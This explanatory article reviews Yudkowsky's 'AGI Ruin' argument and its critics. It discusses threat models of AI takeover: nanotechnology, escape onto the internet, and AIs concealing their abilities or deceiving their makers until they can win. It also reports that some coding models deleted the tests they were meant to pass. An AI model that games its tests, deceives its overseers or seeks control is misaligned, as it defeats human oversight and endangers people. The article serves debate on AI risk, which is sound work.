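# Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" argument that misaligned superintelligence kills everyone by default

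## What "AGI Ruin" claims and where it came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) published the essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The essay uses 43 numbered claims to argue that building superhuman AI with current methods, on our present course, will kill everyone.

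Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at practically all intellectual tasks. Alignment usually means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, but Yudkowsky uses the word for something much weaker in "AGI Ruin".

Yudkowsky called "AGI Ruin" a "poorly organized list of individual rants", and most items contradict a specific hope he had heard from someone. It begins with three remarks, numbered −3 to −1, in which he states his assumptions and how much he is claiming. Items 1 to 9 cover how powerful AI could become and why nobody can simply decline to build it. Items 10 to 36 are technical, and items 37 to 43 are about the people working on the problem.

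### How strong the claim is

Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that carries out some enormous engineering task with a "less than fifty percent" chance of killing more than a billion people. He then lowers the bar further, saying that if anyone survives, the builders have solved alignment. He doesn't ask for provable safety, an AI that shares human values exactly, or one that can settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

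These are different thresholds, but he treats the distance between them as small. He writes that practically all the difficulty is in getting from certain death to something less than certain, and that a team that managed this could probably push the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. He doesn't argue for this in the preamble, but it implies that AI projects are either almost surely fatal or fairly safe, with little in between. Someone who thinks a project might well carry a 20% or 40% risk of disaster already disagrees with him before reaching item 1.

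Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to an advance in machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used a function called the sigmoid inside each artificial neuron, which transmitted training signals badly through many layers. Its later replacement, the ReLU, is just max(x, 0), and it works much better. Alignment may have similarly simple solutions, but he argues that we will make the decisive attempt with the equivalent of sigmoids, whereas science normally has as much time and as many retries as it needs.

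So the thesis is a forecast about what happens by default, meaning on the present course, with present techniques and no major change. In an email exchange in November 2021, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, drafted a summary in which catastrophe follows "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of AI plans. Yudkowsky objected that this ruled out other kinds of solution, and proposed saying that we should expect catastrophe "by default". Showing that some solution could exist therefore does not refute the thesis. But unlike an impossibility proof, the forecast also depends on Yudkowsky being right about deadlines, about companies and governments, and about how fast research can go.

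### Two ideas the list takes for granted

Yudkowsky tells readers who don't already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence to find a different introduction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both ideas in 2012.

Orthogonality is the thesis that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A chess program is a simple example. It searches for moves that raise a score, and if a programmer flips the sign of the score, it searches just as skilfully for the quickest way to lose. If this holds generally, an AI won't necessarily become kind as it becomes more intelligent. However, the thesis is only about which goals are possible, and it leaves open which ones real training will produce.

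Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to survive, gain resources and avoid interference. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI can likewise be dangerous without hating people, if they are in the way of its goal or made of material it can use. His conclusion requires a strong form of the thesis, because a reason to resist interference might be slight enough for other things the AI cares about to outweigh it. For everyone to die, that reason has to outweigh the AI's other concerns, and the AI has to have the means to act on it.

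Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, later wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) because he thought the list emphasized particular technical problems over the basics. The first of his ten points is that once people can build an AGI that does science and engineering at all, it will probably far outperform humans immediately or very soon after.

### The argument as a chain

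Yudkowsky never lays his case out as premises and a conclusion. In the same emails with Shah he asked people to stop calling anything his "main argument" unless he had called it that himself, since he tailors his answers to whoever is asking. Any chain is thus somebody's reconstruction. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, by another LessWrong contributor, regroups the items under the need to solve alignment, the reasons it is hard, the available techniques and the state of the field. For weighing the replies, five steps are more useful:

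1. A superhuman AI could overpower humanity (mainly items 1 and 2).
2. People get one try at running such an AI, because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to make a second (item 3).
3. Training does not install the goal the makers intended, and they can't reliably detect the failure by looking (mainly items 10 to 33).
4. Somebody will build the thing anyway (mainly items 4 to 7).
5. Nobody has a workable plan for any of this (mainly items 37 to 43).

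For everyone to die, the first four must all hold, along with the strong form of instrumental convergence. Somebody has to build the AI, its goal has to be wrong in a way that leaves no room for people, and it has to be able to win before anyone can correct the mistake. The missing plan is instead Yudkowsky's reason for expecting nobody to prevent this in time, and it would hardly matter if alignment turned out to be easy enough to manage without one.

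The probability of a conjunction like this falls quickly as steps are added. Four independent steps at 90% each give about 66%, and even at 97% each they give only about 89%. The conclusion can therefore be near-certain only if every step is near-certain or the steps are strongly correlated. Yudkowsky can reasonably claim some correlation. For example, a very sudden jump in capability would make an AI harder to resist and leave less time for practice, and might also break whatever alignment earlier training had achieved. How much this raises the combined probability depends on how likely the sudden jump is.

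Several steps of the argument could be wrong and the outcome could still be terrible. An AI too weak to defeat all of humanity might kill millions before people shut it down. If humanity can survive dangerous failures, they may come as a series of disasters that engineers learn from. And if training partially works, so that an AI cares a little about people, it might take permanent control of the world and keep them alive. Most of us would call that last outcome a catastrophe, although it counts as solved alignment by the standard in Yudkowsky's preamble.

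This makes it easy to overstate how much his critics concede. Paul Christiano, the best known of them, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". That claim is about who controls the future, and it could be true even if many or all people stayed alive.

The claim that somebody will build AGI anyway is weaker than it can sound. Item 4 opens by denying that we can "just" decide not to build AGI, but Yudkowsky goes on to say that restraint by the powerful actors would delay the deadline. He says it would not lift the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Readers still argue over this item. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a recent item-by-item reassessment, one reader defends it on these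 grounds and adds that a treaty would help a great deal.

The 43 items are not the same as the five steps, so we learn little about the argument by counting the items a critic accepts. Items 16, 18, 19 and 20 each give a separate reason why training might go wrong, and a critic could refute two of them without refuting the step they support. Another critic could accept forty items and still reject the conclusion by denying that we get only one try.

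### Where the list came from

MIRI had worked for years on the mathematics of idealized reasoning agents, hoping to find a foundation for building a safe AI. In 2017 it began a new research push. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had much hope left in it.

MIRI had no research programme it believed in, so it turned to explaining its pessimism. In late 2021 it published long chat logs, the "2021 MIRI Conversations", in which Yudkowsky argued with researchers who expected AI to go better. *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) credits Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares, Richard Ngo, Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Shah; Christiano also took part. Much of the 2022 list, including its impatient tone, is recognizable in these logs. Yudkowsky told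 Shah that people stay optimistic about AGI by thinking about it abstractly. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, they imagine it designing molecular factories, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. In his view, only a concrete example forces them to imagine one system that is both that powerful and that safe.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measures dignity in the log odds of humanity's survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%.

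The chance of survival, plotted against log odds, is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky believed we were far down the flat part, where good work barely changes the percentage and people either give up or start assuming something convenient but false that would make their own plan work. Counting progress in bits of log odds was meant to guard against both, since work that looks futile in percentage terms still counts. It also leaves people in a position to benefit if the pessimistic model turns out to be wrong in a helpful way. Christiano agrees almost entirely on this point, writing that when things look doomed, maximizing log odds is a better policy than betting on one specific way for alignment to be easy.

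The post's date caused confusion, which Yudkowsky had encouraged. The post ends with an imagined reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke. He answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide which mental world to live in. Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that final answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not adopted it as a policy and did not require its staff to share it. Staff views varied, and the five MIRI researchers who answered a survey by Bensinger the year before estimated the risk from misaligned AI at between 66% and 98%.

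Other people disliked the framing more than the arithmetic. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that doom is likely and that the aim is to maximize log odds, but objects that "dignity" is a depressing way to pursue that aim. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) disagrees more fundamentally. He writes that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that things could go many different ways, which is the situation where extra effort counts most.

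"AGI Ruin" followed two months after the April post and gave more of the reasons. Companion pieces came out within weeks. Soares described the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize widely but its alignment does not. He then reviewed other researchers' plans and described the difficulties he thought they missed. Yudkowsky challenged readers to write down, before seeing his own attempt, the principles of an AI that would let people correct it or shut it down.

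### Who replied

In April 2022, before the list appeared, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, published a post criticizing part of its outlook, the idea of planning for a pivotal act. A pivotal act is one large action, made possible by an AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and public affairs, went through the list item by item in June 2022.

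Christiano's reply appeared on 19 June, two weeks after the list. He was then at the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). The reply lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, in what he calls the "same rambling style" as the original. He warns that it is not exhaustive and that he mostly states the disagreements without argument, so several of them record that two experienced people disagree without showing who is right.

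Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, published counterarguments in October 2022 to the general case for existential risk from AI, of which Yudkowsky's argument is one version. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, responded in March 2023 to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Their points apply to the "AGI Ruin" list only where Yudkowsky relies on the same premises.

The nearest thing to a poll is *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022. Eight members of the team anonymously rated each item on the list from "agree" to "disagree", with "unclear" in the middle, and added comments. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind or for all its safety researchers. All eight had read the list at some point, but some worked from the original text when rating and others from summaries of a sentence or two.

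The team itself pointed out that the main flaw in the design was its use of a single rating. People often agreed with a statement as written but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and the team thought afterwards that it should have collected a separate score for each. In item 26, for example, Yudkowsky says that discovering a murderous plan inside a medium-strength AI would not tell anyone how to build a stronger AI without one. One member rated this "mostly agree" but held that being able to make such a discovery would still be very useful.

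The team sorted the ratings within each row from agreement to disagreement, so a column in its tables does not show one person's ratings. We can see how many of the eight accepted a given item, but not whether any one of them accepted every step needed to conclude that everyone dies.

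## Overwhelming capability and the single chance to get alignment right

Critics mostly accept the first item on Yudkowsky's list, that AGI will not be limited by human ability or by the speed at which humans learn. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. He points out that after about a day it had surpassed everything people had ever learned about Go, so the lack of human teachers did not keep it at human level.

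The claim about speed rests on information theory. One bit of evidence, such as the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the probability across competing hypotheses. Twenty such answers could therefore single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones (2^20 = 1,048,576). People usually need far more evidence than that, so a better reasoner could learn much faster from the same data, though the bound doesn't establish how close a real machine could get to it.

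Item 1 was among the items with the most agreement in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, although one rater rejected the implication that AI would pass human level in a sudden jump. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technological hurdles right around human level.

Go is an unusually easy case, though. Its rules are fully known, and a computer can quickly play out millions of games to see which moves win. An AI trying to overpower humanity would have to discover some of the world's rules by experiment.

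### The nanotechnology scenario

In item 2, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonable channel to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power and stop needing human infrastructure. In his example, the AI gets unwitting people to make simple molecular machinery. That machinery builds better machinery, which copies itself, spreads around the planet and kills everyone at the same moment. He calls this a "lower-bound" model, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and might well find something better. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer, an objection he says is less common since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

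Yudkowsky's argument contains a weak claim, that an AI far enough beyond us could defeat humanity somehow, and a strong claim, that a single AI could do it before anyone reacted, by a route like this one. The weak claim is close to true by definition, and one of the DeepMind raters, while agreeing with item 2, remarked that it depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". Another thought a text channel would probably be enough for a takeover if many people tended to follow the AI's advice and nobody was being very careful, but doubted that it would happen the way Yudkowsky describes. His case for a single try relies on the strong claim, because a slow or clumsy takeover might give people time to respond.

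*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) is the most detailed test of the strong claim. It is by titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for the machines that kill everyone in his scenario, and titotal found no use of the phrase before a September 2021 tweet. A related and real research topic, diamondoid mechanosynthesis, aims to build structures out of tiny diamond-like cages by mechanically pushing molecules into place. A small collaboration of scientists took it up in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

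One of the group's simulation papers studied the most basic step, using a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the atoms to carry them, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then ripping it away. In the simulations, one tool design failed four times out of five and another failed every time. A later paper reported that the better design worked reliably, which titotal finds hard to believe. The only experimentalists involved, Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because it is extremely difficult even to image the surface to see whether a step has worked. The project never deposited its first few carbon atoms. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that such factories would arrive by 2010. At the current rate of research, titotal guesses they are at least 60 years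 away, if they ever come.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the comments on titotal's post that all this is evidence about human researchers, whereas the scenario is about a superintelligence. For him the question is whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guesses about a 50% chance of something like a nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would consist of diamondoid. In titotal's view, experiments would be the bottleneck, because an AI that relies on human laboratories has to work at their pace, and one that wants an automated laboratory must first get people to build it. Kokotajlo thinks building the laboratory might take less than a year with an obedient nation helping, but grants that secrecy would probably make the work significantly harder. Both call their numbers guesses.

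But a million superintelligences with a nation working for them already have most of what the nanotechnology was supposed to give them. Even if Kokotajlo is right about what they could build, the strong claim would still lack support, because it is about one hidden AI using strangers who don't know whom they are working for.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of the post used an imaginary ship to argue about how much a failed example should count against the general claim. Alice says the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, she says it will sink anyway, on a sandbar. One reader thought we should then trust her somewhat less. Another replied that her real theory was sabotage, and the boilers were only an illustration. The first reader seems right. If the ten best examples all failed, we would start to doubt that there was a saboteur,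 so one failure has to count a little. The failure of the post's own example counts very little against the weak claim, since a superintelligence might find routes nobody has thought of, but it counts more against the strong claim, because the route in that example made the victory fast, secret and independent of human help.

### How much intelligence can do

Some limits on planning apply to any mind, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, calculated that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce.

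*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the same point about the weather and, more tentatively, about people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so even a superintelligence may be unable to predict some of what a person will do. This would rule out familiar stories in which an AI says a carefully chosen sentence to its operator and sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) dismisses such stories as ridiculous, but concedes that few people's worries depend on them and that humans helped by narrow AI would probably still be no match for a superintelligence.

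An AI wouldn't have to predict everything in advance. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. Another, on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, expected a good planner to choose plans that don't rely on unpredictable things. A driver, for example, can get home without knowing what the traffic will be like in an hour. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop an AI from taking over. Chaos does seem to rule out long, intricate plans without corrections along the way. But an AI that keeps correcting its plans has to keep acting in the world, which gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

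Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that individual intelligence achieves very little by itself. She is responding to the common argument that humanity rules over other animals because it is more intelligent, so anything smarter would rule over us. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of the accumulated knowledge and cooperation of other people. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years to build the atomic bomb, and adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten the work. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than a whole society can.

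Such an AI could read most of what humanity knows, but its power would also depend on what people allowed it to do. If it can't own property or vote, and its owners collect the money for its work, then it gains little by working. Among people, intelligence doesn't clearly outweigh other advantages either. Grace cites an estimate that those with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. People will also have their own AI tools, which narrows the gap between them and an independent AI.

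These are good reasons to doubt that an AI near human level would take over quickly, but they apply less to one far above it. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating, and that the total amount of thinking matters most. She writes that AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably can. Software can also be copied, so one AI could soon be working alongside many copies of itself. Much then depends on how long AI takes to get from near human level to far above it, because people could use that time to learn to deal with AI systems that try to gain power.

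Grace also repeats the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match human values exactly, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning they should destroy us, but most people regard them as a manageable problem. Anyone who answers that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to be deadly, has to add these features to the argument about AI and show that AI systems will differ from corporations in the ways that matter.

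In a reply to Grace, AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and have trouble coordinating, while AI systems can scale much further. Jenner and Treutlein also see no need to show that a slightly superhuman AI could disempower humanity. In their view, people will want AI to do things that are harder than that, and so will keep building more capable systems until one of them could do it.

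A reader objected that this assumes the rest of the world doesn't change. People will get better at controlling AI as it improves, and may use some AIs to keep others in check. Soldiers have become vastly more powerful over the centuries, yet no single soldier can seize even a small city. One of the two granted that their reply had not addressed this well, and suggested that AIs might instead stay within the law while humans gradually lost the ability to get what they want. That is a serious worry, but it mostly gives up the stronger claim that everyone would die in the same second.

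### Weaker systems come first

Christiano accepts the weak claim. He sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm. In disagreement 2, he objects to Yudkowsky's account of how we would reach that point. He expects that before any AI can defeat us decisively with nanotechnology, other AI systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research and development, so an AI capable of nanotechnology would not arrive in a world like ours.

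Christiano's Disagreement 3 is about AIs that hide their abilities until the right moment. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training reinforces whatever scores well, so it selects against any system that holds back. Christiano infers that before we have an AI that can design molecular machines, we will definitely have had one that did something slightly less impressive.

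So far events fit this picture better than Yudkowsky's, since AI systems too weak to overpower anyone already do a growing share of the leading companies' research. But disagreement 3 applies only to abilities that developers reward, and an AI could display all of them while concealing what it meant to do with them. Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. Letting AI systems control armed robots might well bring such a coup forward, but he estimates by less than a year. People would at least have had weaker systems to learn from before the coup, and his other disagreements are largely about how much they could learn.

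### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned. Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to succeed on that try. If we could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed the world, he thinks we would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. The AI in question need not be a designer of nanotechnology. It could also be one that escapes onto the internet and builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers, or one that can work human beings like machinery. His argument combines four items:

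1. A failure on the first critical try leaves nobody to make a second (item 3).
2. Developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong. They have to train it in safe conditions, and its alignment then has to carry over to dangerous ones (item 10).
3. Many alignment problems of a superintelligence won't naturally appear in systems weak enough to be safe (item 13).
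4. Some problems may first appear only when the danger is real, such as an AI having what it sees as a good chance to kill and replace its programmers (item 14).

If all four are true, developers have to solve some problems at the first attempt without ever having met them in their real form.

Item 14 was among the items the DeepMind raters agreed with most strongly, but they were divided over item 13. Those who commented on item 3 mostly agreed with it, but two called it misleading. A third pointed out that it is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction, and doubted that a failed attempt at alignment would necessarily be as irrecoverable as no attempt. A fourth thought that getting alignment right on the first try might depend heavily on holding capability back until alignment works.

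In disagreement 1, Christiano says Yudkowsky conflates the claim that we have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that we can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Researchers have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks' internals that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. But they lack outside pressure to solve alignment, because companies can probably build valuable products without doing so. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

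The accusation is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky says in item 3 that we can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, though he doubts whether it will be enough. In item 13, he writes that for early experiments to work, researchers would have to foresee all the problems that will appear later, produce them deliberately in advance, and find solutions that still work on the real ones. In item 14, he predicts that training against a toy version of a takeover would produce only local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

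Suppose, as an invented example, that ten independent things have to go right on the first critical try. The chance that all ten go right is about 35% if each has a 90% chance, and about 90% if each has a 99% chance. So if earlier experiments can raise every requirement from 90% to 99%, humanity would probably survive having only one try. But suppose they do this for only eight, and the other two, which never show up in safe systems, have a 50% chance each. The overall chance is then about 23%. Yudkowsky can therefore accept that experiments help a great deal and still expect failure, as long as they miss something important. Real requirements would not be independent, and one good idea might meet several at once.

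Disagreement 16 is about how many problems stay hidden. The main example in item 13 is an AI that behaves well to deceive its makers. Yudkowsky guesses, for lack of better information, that about half of all the problems would first appear after this one. Christiano answers that it seems possible to study deception in advance. He grants that people who fail to solve it won't notice the later problems, but says this barely affects the overall odds, since failing would kill them anyway and succeeding would let them study the rest. His argument holds only if some time remains between solving deception and running an AI that could kill everyone. One of the DeepMind raters expected many problems to appear early and many others not until later, if only because differences in degree would become differences in kind.

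Item 10 depends on a large difference between training conditions and dangerous ones. In disagreement 9, Christiano says that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, because developers will keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. One of the DeepMind raters similarly asked why developers wouldn't train for what they want in the dangerous conditions. On this view, alignment methods only have to work on the next model, and developers can then adjust them for the one after. The methods that aligned a 2020 model don't have to work on a superintelligence.

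Gradual progress helps by making each step smaller, but a misaligned AI's conduct could still change abruptly after a slight increase in its abilities. The AI has a reason to behave while it would lose a fight with humanity, and it loses that reason once it expects to win. Such a change could therefore happen even without the sharp capability gains that Yudkowsky also expects.

### Failures in weaker systems

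When the DeepMind team rated the list in 2022, one rater named two alignment failures that people can look for in less intelligent systems. One is reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with the signal that scores it. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI that did well in training pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Since then, some coding models have deleted the tests their programs were supposed to pass, though newer models do this less often.

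The deleted tests fit Christiano's claim that we can learn about alignment from failures before the critical try, because users could see and study a real problem in systems too weak to do great harm. The improvement is only limited evidence that the problem was fixed, since a model that deletes fewer tests could also have learned to cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

But no number of such cases can show that researchers have found all the important problems. None of them includes the situation in item 14, because none of these models had a realistic chance of defeating its makers. Researchers can create analogous situations or study the problem in safe settings, as two DeepMind raters thought, but the result would depend on whether the model detected that the situation was not real.

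In item 31, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose what it reveals, including how intelligent it is, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Most of the DeepMind raters who commented agreed, at least for highly intelligent AI, though one added that with tools for looking inside a network, people don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

So a failed test is more informative than a passed one. Misbehavior reveals a problem, but a model that behaves well may be aligned or may have recognized the test, and the two become harder to tell apart as models improve. A record of lasting repairs would help Christiano's side most. If a fix made for one model still held in several much more capable successors without new patches, that would be good evidence that lessons carry over, although people could still have survived a failure in any of those models.

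## Why training might not produce the intended goals

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They score its outputs with a formula called a loss function, adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) slightly to improve the score, and repeat this many times. Yudkowsky argues that a network can score very well without acquiring what the formula measures as a goal. His main evidence is human evolution.

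### The evolution analogy

Natural selection also works by a score. Genes spread if their carriers pass on more copies, either through their own children or through relatives who share the genes. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. In items 15 and 16, Yudkowsky reasons roughly as follows:

1. Selection optimized our ancestors for this one simple score and nothing else.
2. They ended up wanting things that tended to raise the score at the time, such as sex and sweet food, but not fitness itself.
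3. In the conditions they evolved in, this made little difference to how they behaved.
4. Human intelligence then changed the conditions. People invented contraception, and most who use it don't mind what it does to their genetic fitness.
5. Gradient descent also shapes a system by a score, so an AI's goals may match the score in training and come apart from it later.

Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour diverged from what natural selection favoured only late in the process. Farming began about 40,000 years into what he treats as a 50,000-year human takeoff, and even then people still mostly did what selection favoured, so someone checking on humanity for most of that period would have found nothing wrong.

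Few critics dispute item 16, that training on a score doesn't make an AI want that score. Christiano agrees with it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and adds that a capable enough AI with almost any motivation would score well in training, because scoring well preserves its influence. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists item 16 among the items with the most agreement, though one rater objected that training on a score surely moves a system's goals somewhat in that direction.

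Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, goes further than Yudkowsky and thinks training almost never produces a desire to maximize the training objective. For example, our brains constantly predict what we are about to see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. Pope and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what an AI will want instead.

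Christiano argues (disagreement 18) that selective breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape an AI's training. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities, much later than Yudkowsky expects.

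Pope rejects the analogy altogether, arguing that evolution acts on the genome, which corresponds to an AI's training code. What a person learns in a lifetime, including most of their values, is stored in the brain's connections, which correspond to the AI's weights. Children don't inherit those connections and have to learn afresh. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two training runs of the same code on different data, and unsurprisingly they want different things. Yudkowsky's analogy requires a single trained system that behaves differently in a new setting.

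Ice cream is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a desire that evolution didn't intend. In Pope's account, evolution gave us circuits that reward eating sugar and fat, modern people eat ice cream, and the reward teaches them to want more. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know. He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have attached a desire to it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

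Yudkowsky tried to answer such objections in advance. In item 15 he writes that people will find reasons why the analogy fails for gradient descent, and will thereby ignore the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence. Pope does address that case, but he describes its parts differently. A reader of Pope's post asked what happens if somebody does reward an AI for bad actions. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, an overview of the wider debate, also finds the evolution analogy poor, but his own analogy gives him reasons for concern as well as reassurance.

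Pope's distinction matters less if an AI keeps learning after its release. An AI that learned from its own experience, without anyone checking what it found rewarding, would be in much the same position as a person discovering ice cream. Pope seems right that evolution can't show that failure is nearly certain, but his recipe depends on people continuing to control the rewards. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the broader complaint that a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares relies on vague theory and analogies instead of evidence.

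### Rewarding the right thing

Even an AI that wanted exactly what its training rewarded could be dangerous. If people score its answers, it can get a high score by doing good work, fooling them, or seizing control of whatever records the score (item 18). Nobody knows how to make training point an AI at things in the world rather than at its inputs and rewards (item 19). The difference matters because a webcam can show a pleasant scene while something terrible happens outside the picture. Human raters also make systematic errors, and an AI that learned their judgements perfectly would learn the errors too (item 20). More generally, developers have no way to give a network a chosen inner property or verify that it has one (item 17).

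Christiano agrees that there is probably no reward function we would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize. He has most hope for rewards that "get smarter" along with the AI. One DeepMind rater similarly hoped for oversight that stayed smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit mistakes in the oversight. Another said of item 19 that we have no principled solution but also no great examples of failure, which doesn't justify high confidence either way.

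Mowshowitz (2022), in *On AGI Ruin*, accepts most of the list but thinks item 20 goes too far. He imagines an AI that gives whatever answer a realistic team of evaluators, judging each answer separately, would rate highest. Like politicians, it would tell people what they liked to hear and sometimes choose an error over the truth. But he thinks a careful user could probably still use it to complete Yudkowsky's enormous engineering task without killing a billion people. For item 20 to be lethal, the AI has to plan ahead, giving answers now that will help it control its later scores.

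### The sharp left turn

In item 21, Yudkowsky explains why he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment. If a network has a false belief about the world, it makes wrong predictions and gets a worse score, and gradient descent corrects the belief. It doesn't correct goals in the same way. Suppose one AI's goal is to help its users and another's is to get high ratings, and both give the same answers throughout training. Their scores are identical, so training doesn't favour the first over the second.

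In item 22, Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why brains that evolved for life on the ground could get people to the Moon. He sees no equally simple core of alignment that training could produce.

Together these two items predict the sharp left turn, in which an AI's capabilities generalize but its alignment doesn't. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects this to happen once AI systems start to work very well far outside their training, in areas where they can reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. Yudkowsky also expects greater intelligence to open up drastically new options (item 12), and a fast gain in capabilities to break many safeguards at about the same time (item 15).

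The DeepMind raters split over items 15, 21 and 22. One thought AI development would get "very crazy very fast" around human level, while another pointed out that fast progress need not be discontinuous. A third rejected item 12 because it relies on the sharp left turn, which they considered unlikely. One rater suggested "help this agent" as a simple core of alignment.

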